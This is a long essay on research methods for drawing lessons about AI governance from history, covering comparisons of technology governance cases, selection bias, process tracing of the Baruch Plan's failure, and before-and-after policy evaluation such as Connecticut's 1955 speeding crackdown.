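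If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, requires large resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, he concludes that elements of nuclear governance may suit it, perhaps including an IAEA for AI. If it poses minimal risks, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous and easy to develop, he prefers the model of genetic engineering and warns against aggressive controls like those on encryption. He ends by quoting the scholar Matthijs Maas: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

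This is a careful way to use history, but each conclusion is based on certain features AI shares with an earlier technology, and four cases cannot establish that those features determined how governance turned out.

### How many explanations fit

The table below codes Vermeer's cases on five yes-or-no features. The first three come from his table and the other two from his account of each history. The table omits barriers to entry because Vermeer's entry for the internet, "decreasing over time", does not fit a yes-or-no coding. The coding for genetic engineering reflects the 1970s, the period Vermeer's table describes. The coding and the calculations that follow are illustrative.

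| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lasting consensus on norms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Security aims conflict with commerce | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Governance mostly succeeded** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

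Three features separate encryption, where governance failed, from the three successes. Governance may have failed because the government had no physical asset to control, because consensus broke down, or because the controls hurt American business. The failure may also have required two of these conditions together, or all three. The method of agreement cannot isolate the cause, since the three successes share all three advantages. The method of difference cannot either, because nuclear technology and encryption are both risky and dual-use but differ in all the other features at once.

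The explanations also lead to conflicting advice. Suppose that governments can track AI chips, that experts disagree about the dangers of AI, and that export controls on chips cost companies a lot of money. The controls should work if success depends on having physical assets to track, but they will probably fail if it depends on expert consensus.

These are only the simplest explanations. Five yes-or-no features make 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. A complete rule for predicting success or failure assigns one of those two outcomes to each combination, so there are 2³² such rules, or about 4.3 billion. The four technologies cover four combinations, leaving the outcomes of the other 28 unknown, so 2²⁸ rules, or 268,435,456, fit all four cases.

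The four cases eliminate 15 of every 16 rules. But for any combination outside the table, including the one just supposed for AI, exactly half of the remaining rules predict success and half predict failure. A fifth technology with a new combination would halve the remaining rules to about 134 million. Identifying a single rule would require cases covering all 32 combinations, and would work only if chance played no part and every case was coded correctly.

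Coding errors are a risk here. Vermeer defines a governance failure as an outcome that people broadly consider bad and that results from a breach of existing controls. Much of the harm he reports from encryption policy came from the controls themselves rather than from a breach of them, so encryption fits his definition poorly. If encryption didn't count as a failure, the table would contain no failures to explain. The case of the gene-edited babies is also hard to classify. It fits the definition of a failure because one scientist broke the rules, but heritable gene editing could also count as a case of restraint because nearly everyone else followed them.

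Some of Vermeer's better evidence compares the same technology at different times, which is close to Lijphart's advice to choose similar cases. The NSA's encryption policy had some success while universities accepted the agency's concerns, but it failed after that consensus ended. Encryption was no more a physical asset in 1980 than in 1996, so physical assets cannot explain the change. Similarly, genetic engineering researchers in the 1970s agreed on the risks and kept to their pause, while their successors disagreed about a moratorium on editing embryos.

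These comparisons favour consensus over physical assets as the explanation, but they have a confounder. Commercial demand for encryption grew enormously between 1980 and 1996, which could have destroyed the consensus and separately made the controls too costly to keep. Vermeer notes that embryo editing also involved larger commercial interests and more people with a stake in it, and that the disputes had become more ethical and less technical. Lijphart makes a similar point about countries, which are not really the same at different times.

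### Choosing cases by how they turned out

People usually remember technologies and treaties because they went very well or very badly. Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, explains why choosing cases by their outcomes distorts conclusions. Researchers who study only cases with the outcome of interest can't tell whether the features those cases share are less common in cases without that outcome. Geddes re-examined three well-known studies in comparative politics, using cases chosen without regard to their outcomes, and reached a different conclusion each time.

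Suppose someone studies 10 celebrated arms agreements and finds that 8 had inspections, but overlooks 40 forgotten agreements that failed. How strongly the finding supports inspections depends on how many of those 40 also had them.

| If inspections were present in... | Success rate with inspections | Success rate without inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of the 40 failures | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
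| 8 of the 40 failures | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 34 (6%) |

In the first row, inspections make no difference to the success rate, while in the second, agreements with inspections succeed about eight times as often as those without. The 10 successes look the same in both rows, so a researcher who studied only successes could not tell the two situations apart. A researcher who studied only famous failures would have the same difficulty.

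Adding cases with the other outcome helps only if the researcher then compares how likely the outcome is with and without the supposed cause. Geddes challenged Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats contributed to the revolutions in France, Russia and China. The cases Geddes added are strong evidence against the idea that such a threat always leads to revolution, or that revolution never happens without one. But Sekhon shows that the same data support the weaker claim that a threat makes revolution more likely. He still agrees with Geddes's criticism of how Skocpol chose her cases, and adds that Skocpol did not provide the data needed to compare the probability of revolution with and without a threat.

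Vermeer includes both successes and failures, so he did not simply select on the outcome. He chose his technologies mainly because influential people already propose their governance models for AI, and also because they differ in instructive ways. But people seldom propose forgotten models, so this method tends to leave out technologies whose governance was adequate or useless without attracting much notice.

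In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) chose five international security arrangements because they concern dual-use technologies. Their first lesson is that verification is essential. They contrast the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, with the nuclear and chemical agreements, which have them. They also describe a case of suspected or proven non-compliance for each arrangement.

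| Arrangement | Formal inspections | Non-compliance described | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Yes | Iran's secret nuclear programme | An opposition group exposed it in 2002; inspectors then confirmed a violation |
| START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms | Yes | Russia's refusal of inspections | In the open |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Syria's continued use of chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | International investigations |
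| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports | No | Russia's obstruction of updates to the control lists | In the open |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme | Defectors exposed it in 1989 and 1992 |

All five are arrangements that states concluded, so the sample excludes failed negotiations such as the one over the Baruch Plan. The study therefore can't show whether demanding inspections makes agreement less likely. It also can't show how an agreement affects states that choose to join, compared with those that stay out.

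Even among the five, the evidence for verification is weaker than the lesson suggests. People outside the inspection system exposed both of the large secret programmes. Inspectors still helped by officially confirming Iran's violation, and their findings led to UN sanctions. But the absence of inspectors may not explain why the Soviet Union could cheat for so long. When the United States rejected a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001, its ambassador argued that a violator could still hide significant work in undeclared facilities. If biological weapons work is easier to hide than nuclear work, that would explain both why the convention has no inspectors and why the Soviet programme stayed secret.

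Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, makes a better-designed comparison in a chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. He asks why some weapons bans succeeded and others failed, so he compares examples of both. In the Second World War, European states refrained from using poison gas against one another on the battlefield, but Germany and Britain failed in their attempt to spare each other's civilians from bombing. The countries, the war and the leaders were the same. Scharre argues that the gas ban held because "no gas" is a simple line that everyone can recognise, while a limit on bombing invites disputes about targets and accidents.

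Comparing bombing with gas comes much closer to the method of difference than comparing reactors with software does. But bombing and gas differ in more than how clear the rules on their use were. Commanders may have expected more military benefit from bombing, for example, and so been less willing to give it up. Scharre also adds a second condition, the fear of retaliation in kind, and notes that Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none.

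### What theory, counterexamples and combined causes can add

One could object that most of the 268 million rules are absurd. For example, nobody believes that governance succeeds when a technology is risky and dual-use but fails when it is only risky, unless some third feature is present. Theory can eliminate such rules before anyone looks at the cases. If we assume that controllable assets and consensus can only help governance, while risk, dual use and conflict with commerce can only hurt it, only 5,572 of the 268 million rules remain.

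This is a huge reduction, but it does not settle the question about AI chips, because the 5,572 remaining rules include both the rule that only physical assets matter and the rule that only consensus matters. The assumed directions are also open to doubt. Vermeer suggests that a shared wish to avoid certain dangers may be the strongest motive for rivals to cooperate, in which case a greater risk could help governance. The theory also needs support from outside the four cases. Someone who infers from nuclear governance that physical assets matter cannot then use that belief to explain nuclear governance.

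A single case can still refute a claim of necessity, such as the claim that governance never succeeds unless private companies help to run it. Vermeer reports that private parties had little opportunity to take part in nuclear governance, so if nuclear governance succeeded, that claim is false. The refutation assumes that the historian has judged the case correctly and that the claim really was about necessity. Vermeer makes the weaker claim that public-private cooperation is essential to most technology governance, which the nuclear case does not refute.

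Lijphart warns against rejecting a general claim because of one counterexample, and admits to having done this himself. He had disputed Giovanni Sartori's thesis that extreme multiparty systems tend to be unstable by citing the Netherlands between the wars, which had six significant parties and was stable. One exception cannot refute a claim about what usually happens. Even a successful refutation only rules out one explanation, without showing which of the others is right.

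The sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis to study causes that work only in combination and outcomes that several combinations can produce. The researcher lists every possible combination of features in a table, places each case in its row and records the outcome. If the outcome occurred in two rows that differ in only one feature, that feature made no difference given the others, and the researcher can drop it.

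In Vermeer's four cases, nuclear technology and the internet differ only in risk, and nuclear technology and genetic engineering differ only in dual use. If the analyst assumes nothing about the 28 combinations of conditions that none of the cases represents, the result is that governance succeeded where there were physical assets, consensus and no conflict with commerce, and where the technology was also either risky or dual-use. That last condition makes little sense as a cause, and appears because none of the four technologies was both safe and purely civilian. If the analyst instead fills in the missing outcomes in whatever way gives the simplest answer, the result is the same three rival explanations, any of which is enough by itself.

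The technique therefore needs either more cases or good reasons for filling in the empty rows, and it assumes that the researcher has chosen the right features and coded them correctly. Ragin's *The Challenge of Small (and Medium) N Research* lists the practical obstacles to using more cases: methods for a medium number of cases are underdeveloped, many cases are hard to know in depth, and the number of pairs to compare grows as N(N−1)/2, from 6 for four cases to 496 for 32. A researcher could get to 32 by studying individual inspection regimes instead of whole technologies, but most of those regimes would concern technologies far less dangerous than the ones that prompted the question.

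Comparison is still useful for other purposes. Seawright thinks it sharpens concepts and provides material for theories about when a cause operates, and Vermeer's report does both. Its readers will know to ask whether a proposed AI rule has something physical to control. Scholars who compare a few cases also seldom rely only on yes-or-no tables. *Strategies of Causal Inference in Small-N Analysis* (Mahoney 2000) distinguishes such comparisons from ranking cases by degree and from analysing the evidence within each case.

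Evidence from within a single case can sometimes separate explanations that fit a comparison of several cases equally well. The export controls on encryption are a good candidate for process tracing, which tests rival explanations against the steps that led to an outcome. If the lack of physical assets to control was decisive, the records should show strong encryption spreading abroad as copied software that customs officers could not stop. If the harm to business was decisive, the records should show officials relaxing the controls under pressure from companies that were losing sales, whether or not the controls were keeping encryption out of foreign hands.

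## What one case can show from the inside, tested on the Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan is a good case for trying process tracing. The talks over it failed only once, but they left memoranda, drafts, cables, speeches and memoirs. Each explanation of the failure implies something different about what those records should contain.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

In the 1990s the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two of the method's tests, and the factory whose accidents fell from 20 to 12 illustrates both. If the rule about switching off machines caused the fall, the accidents that disappeared should mostly have been cleaning accidents. This is a hoop test, which means that failing it rules the explanation out. If the missing accidents were all falls from ladders, the rule did not prevent them. Passing the test proves little, though, since cleaning accidents would also have decreased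 if the machines had run less and needed less cleaning.

Now suppose the foreman's log records several occasions when someone pressed the start button while a colleague had a hand in the machine, and nothing happened because the colleague had cut the power. Those entries are a smoking gun, because they would be hard to explain unless the rule had prevented injuries. But the rule could prevent injuries in plenty of factories that keep no such log, so the absence of one would hardly count against the explanation.

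Another political scientist, Andrew Bennett, showed in the 2010s that both tests follow from Bayes' rule, which governs how far evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

The table below uses invented probabilities and starts from a 50 per cent belief in explanation A.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if A is true | Chance if B is true | Belief in A if the evidence turns up | Belief in A if it does not |
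|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

Most historical evidence is weaker than either kind. The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman, who wrote guidelines for this approach in 2017, want researchers to compare an explanation with a specific rival that cannot be true at the same time. The researcher supposes that each explanation in turn is true and asks how likely the evidence would then be. They admit that nobody can set these probabilities beyond dispute, but they think writing them down is useful mainly because it shows scholars exactly where they disagree.

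### From the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to the Soviet bomb

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee turned to a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large federal power agency, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the resulting plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. The consultants thought inspections alone could not work. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium mines and run every activity with a military use, while states kept harmless research and power plants. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a great advantage if the arrangement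 collapsed.

The report did not discuss how to punish a violator, which the consultants considered a political question. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that they saw their scheme as a warning system. They estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and the other states could go to war in the meantime.

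Also in March, President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the report. He left mining and refining to private industry and asked for a survey of Soviet uranium as an early step. He also added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. By Wu's account, the Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed penalties when Baruch met them, because they thought the idea unworkable in the political conditions of the time. Truman sided with Baruch.

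Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed its order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. In July the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the Americans decided whether to go on with the game.

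That December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. American estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb had ranged from 5 to 25 years. They tested one in August 1949, and the UN talks, stalemated for over a year, stopped that November.

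### American terms or Soviet determination

One explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that the American terms were the problem, and Stalin would have accepted some other form of control that Washington could realistically have offered, perhaps the original Acheson-Lilienthal version. The rival explanation is that he was determined to have the bomb and would have refused any such offer.

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article in a Los Alamos laboratory magazine, comes closer to the first. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. A Soviet document showing this would be close to a smoking gun, because a leader opposed to all control would have had little reason to prefer one plan to the other. Summerscales cites no such document. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian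 he interviewed, attributes the rejection partly to Soviet dislike of Western inspectors, but the earlier plan would also have sent inspectors.

The explanation must also pass a hoop test. If Baruch's changes sank the plan, Soviet objections should have concentrated on what he changed. In July 1946, Gromyko did attack the loss of the veto. But *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked in its first detailed criticism why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the transition, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had set no date for stopping production either. A demand common to both American plans is therefore a more plausible cause of the failure than Baruch alone. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history published by the US energy department, American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the overall scheme.

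The best evidence for Soviet determination is that Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, months before anyone had written either plan. How far this should move us depends on how likely he was to do so in each case. Suppose that the two explanations start out equally probable. A Stalin who was set on having the bomb would almost certainly have begun such a programme, so let the probability be 0.9. A Stalin who was open to a deal might well have begun one as insurance, so let it be 0.5. (All the probabilities here are illustrative.)

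(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.64

The probability of Soviet determination rises from 50 to 64 per cent. The change is modest for such a striking fact because the Americans also kept building bombs while they negotiated, so a country could run a bomb programme and still make offers. The result also depends on the starting probability, since 20 per cent would rise to 31 and 80 per cent would rise to 88.

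Other evidence points the other way, but only weakly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from the last months of 1946. In November Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. He might have approved because he was willing to bargain, but he also had a reason to approve if he had no intention of giving up the bomb. Four weeks earlier, a scientific adviser had warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. If the probability of approval was 0.6 for a Stalin open to a deal and 0.4 for a determined one, the 64 per cent falls back to about 55.

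Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb. He knew Stalin and the negotiations, though by then he also knew that the Soviet bomb programme had succeeded. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Soviet determination was partly a response to American policy, and the two explanations are harder to separate than they appear in the arithmetic.

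Soviet determination is still the likelier explanation, since Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of control. But there was at least one chance to learn more, in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control agency could take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu suggests that the Americans may have missed an opportunity by not asking what those cases were. A generous answer would have been good evidence that a deal was possible, and an evasive one would have strengthened the case that it was not.

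Wu also reports the theory that Stalin might have tolerated foreign inspectors if Washington had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. She says this could not be proved or disproved when she wrote. Process tracing cannot avoid such questions, because each explanation of the plan's failure includes a claim about what Stalin would have done if he had been offered different terms.

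### Nine lessons and two cautions

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for the sake of people who may have to govern AI or other powerful technologies. They drew nine lessons from it:

- Radical proposals can become official policy in the right circumstances.
- The supporters and opponents of control will have differing reasons.
- Support from hard-headed believers in national interest is possible and may be crucial.
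- Secrecy and security will play a central part.
- Public opinion will probably have a powerful influence.
- Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents may call them naive.
- Policymakers mostly muddle through.
- A workable agreement is hard to reach.
- Attempts to cooperate carry risks of their own.

One case supports some of these claims much better than others. The American government adopted a plan for a UN agency with sweeping powers over an industry, which is enough to show that a radical proposal can become official policy. The claim that secrecy will play a central part next time is a prediction about other cases. It is plausible, but mainly because governments have been secretive about many other weapons, which is evidence from outside the Baruch Plan.

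Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the period is close to a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise relying less on the outcome and more on events along the way, such as how officials responded to new information and formed their beliefs. This is sensible, but a large number of documents can make it seem that there is more evidence than there is. Soviet diplomats had little freedom to depart from Stalin's line, so a hundred of their speeches may provide little more evidence than one.

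Their other caution is that historians have written much less about the Soviet side, so the study deals mostly with the United States. We know that vanity was one reason Baruch wrote his own plan, that Truman soon regretted appointing him and that Byrnes needlessly offended the French, but we know far less about any comparable blunders in Moscow. A historian who works mainly from American papers will mostly find American mistakes. The gap also affects the tests. Even if Stalin had ordered his diplomats to reject every possible plan, the order might never have reached an open archive, so not having found such an order is weak evidence that he was open to a deal.

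Despite these cautions, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the talks. This conclusion goes beyond what happened to what would have happened under other conditions. One of their main reasons is a general argument about arms control: inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets and made the Soviet Union less safe. They think only drastic changes might have led to success, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides.

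If they are right, Baruch's veto clause made no difference to the outcome, even though Soviet diplomats gave it as a reason for refusing. In the notation used for the factory, Y₁ is the result with the clause and Y₀ the result without it, and both are failures. The reason people give for a decision is therefore not enough to establish what caused it.

### Whether a visible disaster produces cooperation

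The Baruch Plan also bears on the idea that governments will cooperate over a dangerous technology once a disaster has made the danger plain. Few disasters have been as visible as Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Yet within 17 months the main attempt at international control had reached deadlock, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came only in 1968. A visible disaster is therefore not enough to produce cooperation soon afterwards, although it may still make cooperation more likely, since one failure cannot refute that possibility.

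The steps between the bombings and the deadlock are more informative than the final result. Zaidi and Dafoe think that fear of atomic weapons, the recent world war, new international institutions and lobbying by scientists all helped the Acheson-Lilienthal Report win support. But the bombings also led the Soviet Union to speed up its own atomic project and Britain to restart one it had paused. They showed both how dangerous the weapon was and how valuable it would be to own. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that future technologies may not do such visible harm before governments try to control them. If an AI system did cause a disaster that revealed a formidable new power, governments might again conclude that the technology was both dangerous and worth having.

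The idea of international control did not depend on Hiroshima either. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed it to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, and two senior American science officials suggested international inspections that September. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* traces the idea back to British proposals of the 1920s for international control of aviation, and argues that the aeroplane and the fear of bombing laid the foundation for the response to the atomic bomb. Some of the enthusiasm for control in 1946 might therefore have existed even if the Americans had only tested the bomb in a desert.

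A disaster may also encourage the wrong kind of proposal. Lilienthal thought so. In 1963 he told an audience at Princeton that an obsession with the bomb's destructive power had led him and his colleagues to seek a single "Grand Solution" as sweeping as the threat. His recollection is some evidence of why the Americans asked for so much in 1946, though it doesn't prove that a more modest offer would have succeeded.

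Poison gas is a better example for those who expect disasters to help bring about agreements. Summerscales recounts that states largely disregarded an 1899 ban on gas projectiles. After the gas attacks of the First World War, they agreed on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and the major powers mostly kept gas off the battlefield in the Second World War. But the protocol asked for much less than Baruch did, since it banned using gas but not possessing it. Crediting Hiroshima with the 1968 treaty is less convincing, because if a disaster can take 23 years to produce an agreement, almost any later agreement can be credited to it.

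### Szilard's secrecy and the missing comparison

Two studies of the bomb's origins examine what a few scientists achieved by keeping quiet. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared its military use. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Szilard urged Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to publish further results after news of nuclear fission spread in January 1939. Joliot-Curie's team in France published anyway, and its article of 22 April showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a weapons project in the war office followed.

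Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions, which nobody had independently checked. His secret patent of 1934 neither kept the idea hidden nor brought it to the military's attention. He did get physicists to withhold many sensitive results, and Grace judges that his efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. She adds that the delay may not have mattered much, because the German project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

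Physicists did withhold papers, but the claim that this slowed the German project is an inference about what would have happened if they had published. It assumes that German scientists would have made faster progress with those results and would not soon have found them independently. Grace makes a similar inference when she concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. The timing fits, but Ord reports that once physicists knew of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. German physicists might have reached the same conclusion without the French article, perhaps a few months later. No country can serve as a comparison, because physicists everywhere could read the same journal.

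Ord calls the development of the bomb "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted it. The five attempts help to show which technical steps were hard, but they were not independent. For two years, American scientists overlooked a flaw that would have made their uranium bomb fizzle, until the British told them about it. Soviet spies copied from both countries. Ord warns that the process was complex and partly random, and might turn out differently if repeated.

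Ord has stronger evidence for a claim about what might have been in engineering. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges as a way to separate the uranium needed for a bomb. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor innovations, all based on existing techniques. Ord infers that wartime engineers could have done the same. The later work in effect tested this claim, since uranium behaves the same way in any decade, but nobody can test how 1939 would have gone without the French article or 1946 without Baruch.

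### What explaining one failure leaves unknown

If new documents proved that Stalin would have refused any offer, historians would know why the Baruch Plan failed. A diplomat preparing for talks on AI would also know some good questions to ask, such as whether the rival has already begun a crash programme and which side the early stages of a deal would leave exposed. But she would still not know how often rivals are as determined as Stalin, or how much a softer clause on penalties improves the chances of a deal with a less determined rival.

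One failed negotiation tells us little about how often such talks succeed. If talks of this kind have a fixed chance of success, and every value from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely before 1946, then after one failure a 95 per cent range for that chance runs from about 1 to 84 per cent. With more archives, historians could explain the failure better, but they would still have only one negotiation. Estimating how a clause like Baruch's affects the chance of success would require negotiations with such a clause and comparable ones without it.

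## When before-and-after comparison can measure a policy's effect

Negotiations like the one over the Baruch Plan are rare, but many policies aim to change something that officials count every month or year, such as road deaths or cigarette sales. A before-and-after comparison estimates a policy's effect as the change in such a count after the policy is adopted. The method is popular and easy to get wrong because it needs only two numbers.

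### What an observed change consists of

A count can change for several reasons at once, and the records show only the sum:

observed change = effect of the policy + existing trend + other events + change in measurement

Take the factory whose accidents fell from 20 to 12 after it adopted a rule about switching off machines. The fall of eight might break down like this (the figures are again invented):

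−8 = −3 − 1 − 2 − 2

In this example, the books show eight fewer accidents, of which the rule prevented three. Machines that had been getting safer every year account for one more, and a drop in orders accounts for two. The other two accidents happened but went unrecorded because a new form left no space for minor cuts. The books show only the total decline, so an investigator has to estimate the other three effects, or show that they are close to zero, before she can say anything about the effect of the rule.

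In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley examined 16 research designs against a checklist of 12 common threats to validity, which are reasons a study might wrongly attribute a change to a policy. Many of the designs are quasi-experiments, in which the researcher does not control who gets the policy.

### Connecticut's crackdown on speeding

In 1955, 324 people died in car accidents in Connecticut, a record for the decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days on a first conviction, 60 days on a second and indefinitely on a third. Ribicoff appointed the local judges, and he threatened not to reappoint any who seemed lax. In 1956, deaths fell to 284. He credited the programme with saving 40 lives, a reduction of 12.3 per cent.

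Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), listed six threats to this conclusion.

| Threat | What goes wrong | How it might apply in Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| History | Some other event changed the outcome | 1956 might have been unusually dry, or that year's cars much safer |
| Maturation | A gradual change was already under way | Roads and medical care were improving |
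| Testing | Measuring the outcome changed people's behaviour | News of the record death toll might have made drivers more careful |
| Instrumentation | Officials began to measure the outcome differently | A different agency might have taken over the records |
| Instability | The outcome varies a lot from year to year anyway | Deaths had risen and fallen before the crackdown |
| Regression | The policy followed an extreme value, which was unlikely to recur | The high toll of 1955 prompted the crackdown |

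Some of these threats turned out to be minor. Campbell and Ross did not consider the weather or the new cars plausible explanations, and they found no sign that the state had changed how it counted deaths. Such changes can greatly affect recorded figures. Recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when the civil service took over the records from the local police.

The most serious threat was regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme value to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose, for illustration, that a state's road deaths vary by chance around a steady average of 280 a year, with a standard deviation of 20, and that its governors act only after the worst year in five. The worst of five such years averages about 303 deaths, and the year after it averages 280, like any other. Deaths would therefore fall by about 23, on average, after a governor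 acted, even if the policy had no effect.

A longer record makes Ribicoff's claim look weaker. Campbell and Ross plotted deaths from 1951 to 1959 and found that the fall of 1956 was the largest, but only slightly larger than those of 1952, 1954 and 1958, and less than half the size of the rise in 1955. But deaths did not rise again in any of the next three years, which had not happened earlier in the record.

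Deaths per 100,000 people also fell in 1956 in the neighbouring states of New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, and Rhode Island's fall was steeper than Connecticut's. But over the next three years Rhode Island's rate climbed while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and the four neighbours as a group grew every year. Regression to the mean can explain a fall just after a terrible year, but it does not plausibly explain a gap that keeps growing.

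The best evidence for the crackdown therefore comes from the years after Ribicoff claimed success, and his figure of 40 lives saved is the weakest part of the case. Glass (1968), in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, compared the change in Connecticut with the change in each neighbouring state, but even this better evidence was on the border of statistical significance, at between 5 and 7 per cent. Campbell and Ross concluded that there was "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had reduced deaths.

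The neighbouring states were also an imperfect comparison, because their residents made up much of the traffic on Connecticut's roads and some of these drivers may have slowed down at home too. If so, the crackdown saved lives in those states as well, and the comparison understates its effect. More distant states would avoid this problem but would probably differ more in weather and driving habits.

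### Compliance is not effect

The crackdown changed what officials did. Licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. A simple before-and-after comparison works well when a change is this large and no other explanation is plausible, so no comparison state is needed to show that the governor's decree caused the rise.

It is less certain whether drivers obeyed. Speeding offences fell as a share of all traffic violations, but Campbell and Ross note that police and prosecutors may have overlooked minor speeding, or charged it as something else, because the penalty was so severe. Courts also acquitted a larger share of people charged with speeding. Many people kept driving after losing their licences, and suspensions for doing so rose from almost none to between 4 and 6 per cent of all suspensions.

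These figures measure enforcement and compliance, but the policy was meant to save lives. If most fatal crashes had causes other than speeding, every driver could have obeyed the speed limit without deaths falling much. Similarly, a law could get every AI developer to publish a safety plan without making any AI system safer, so counting the published plans would not measure the law's effect on safety.

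### Interrupted time series

Connecticut's nine-year record is an interrupted time series. The researcher projects the earlier record forward and checks whether the outcome departs from the projection when the policy begins. The earlier record must be long enough to show the trend and the usual variation, and stable enough to project from. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, rank this design among the most powerful quasi-experiments, especially when researchers add safeguards. In one of their examples, the pattern of monthly road deaths changed in San Diego and Arizona around the time of new driving laws in 1982. Deaths showed no comparable change in El Paso, Texas, where the law had stayed the same.

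Even a sharp change when a law takes effect may not be due to the law itself. *Converging Science and Policy*, a study of monthly crashes around a drink-driving law in Arizona, attributed a significant reduction to the publicity campaigns. A state that copied the law without the publicity might get a different result.

### Difference-in-differences

If an untreated group is available, the researcher can subtract its change from that of the treated group:

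effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

The comparison measures the policy's effect only if the treated and untreated groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy, even if they started at different levels. The untreated group's change then shows what would have happened to the treated group anyway.

California's tobacco programme is a case where the trends were not parallel. In November 1988, voters approved Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, paid for anti-smoking campaigns and prompted many towns to ban smoking in restaurants and workplaces. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), report that Californians smoked 22.5 fewer packs a year per person than the national average before the vote and 40.4 fewer ten years later. Difference-in-differences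 would put the effect at 40.4 − 22.5 = 17.9 fewer packs a year per person.

The same formula also gives an effect for the 1980s, before the programme existed. This table shows the formula applied to the cigarette sales that Abadie and colleagues report for 1980 and 1988.

| Packs sold per person | 1980 | 1988 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 120.2 | 90.1 | −30.1 |
| Average of 38 other states | 136.6 | 114.2 | −22.4 |
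| Difference | | | −7.7 |

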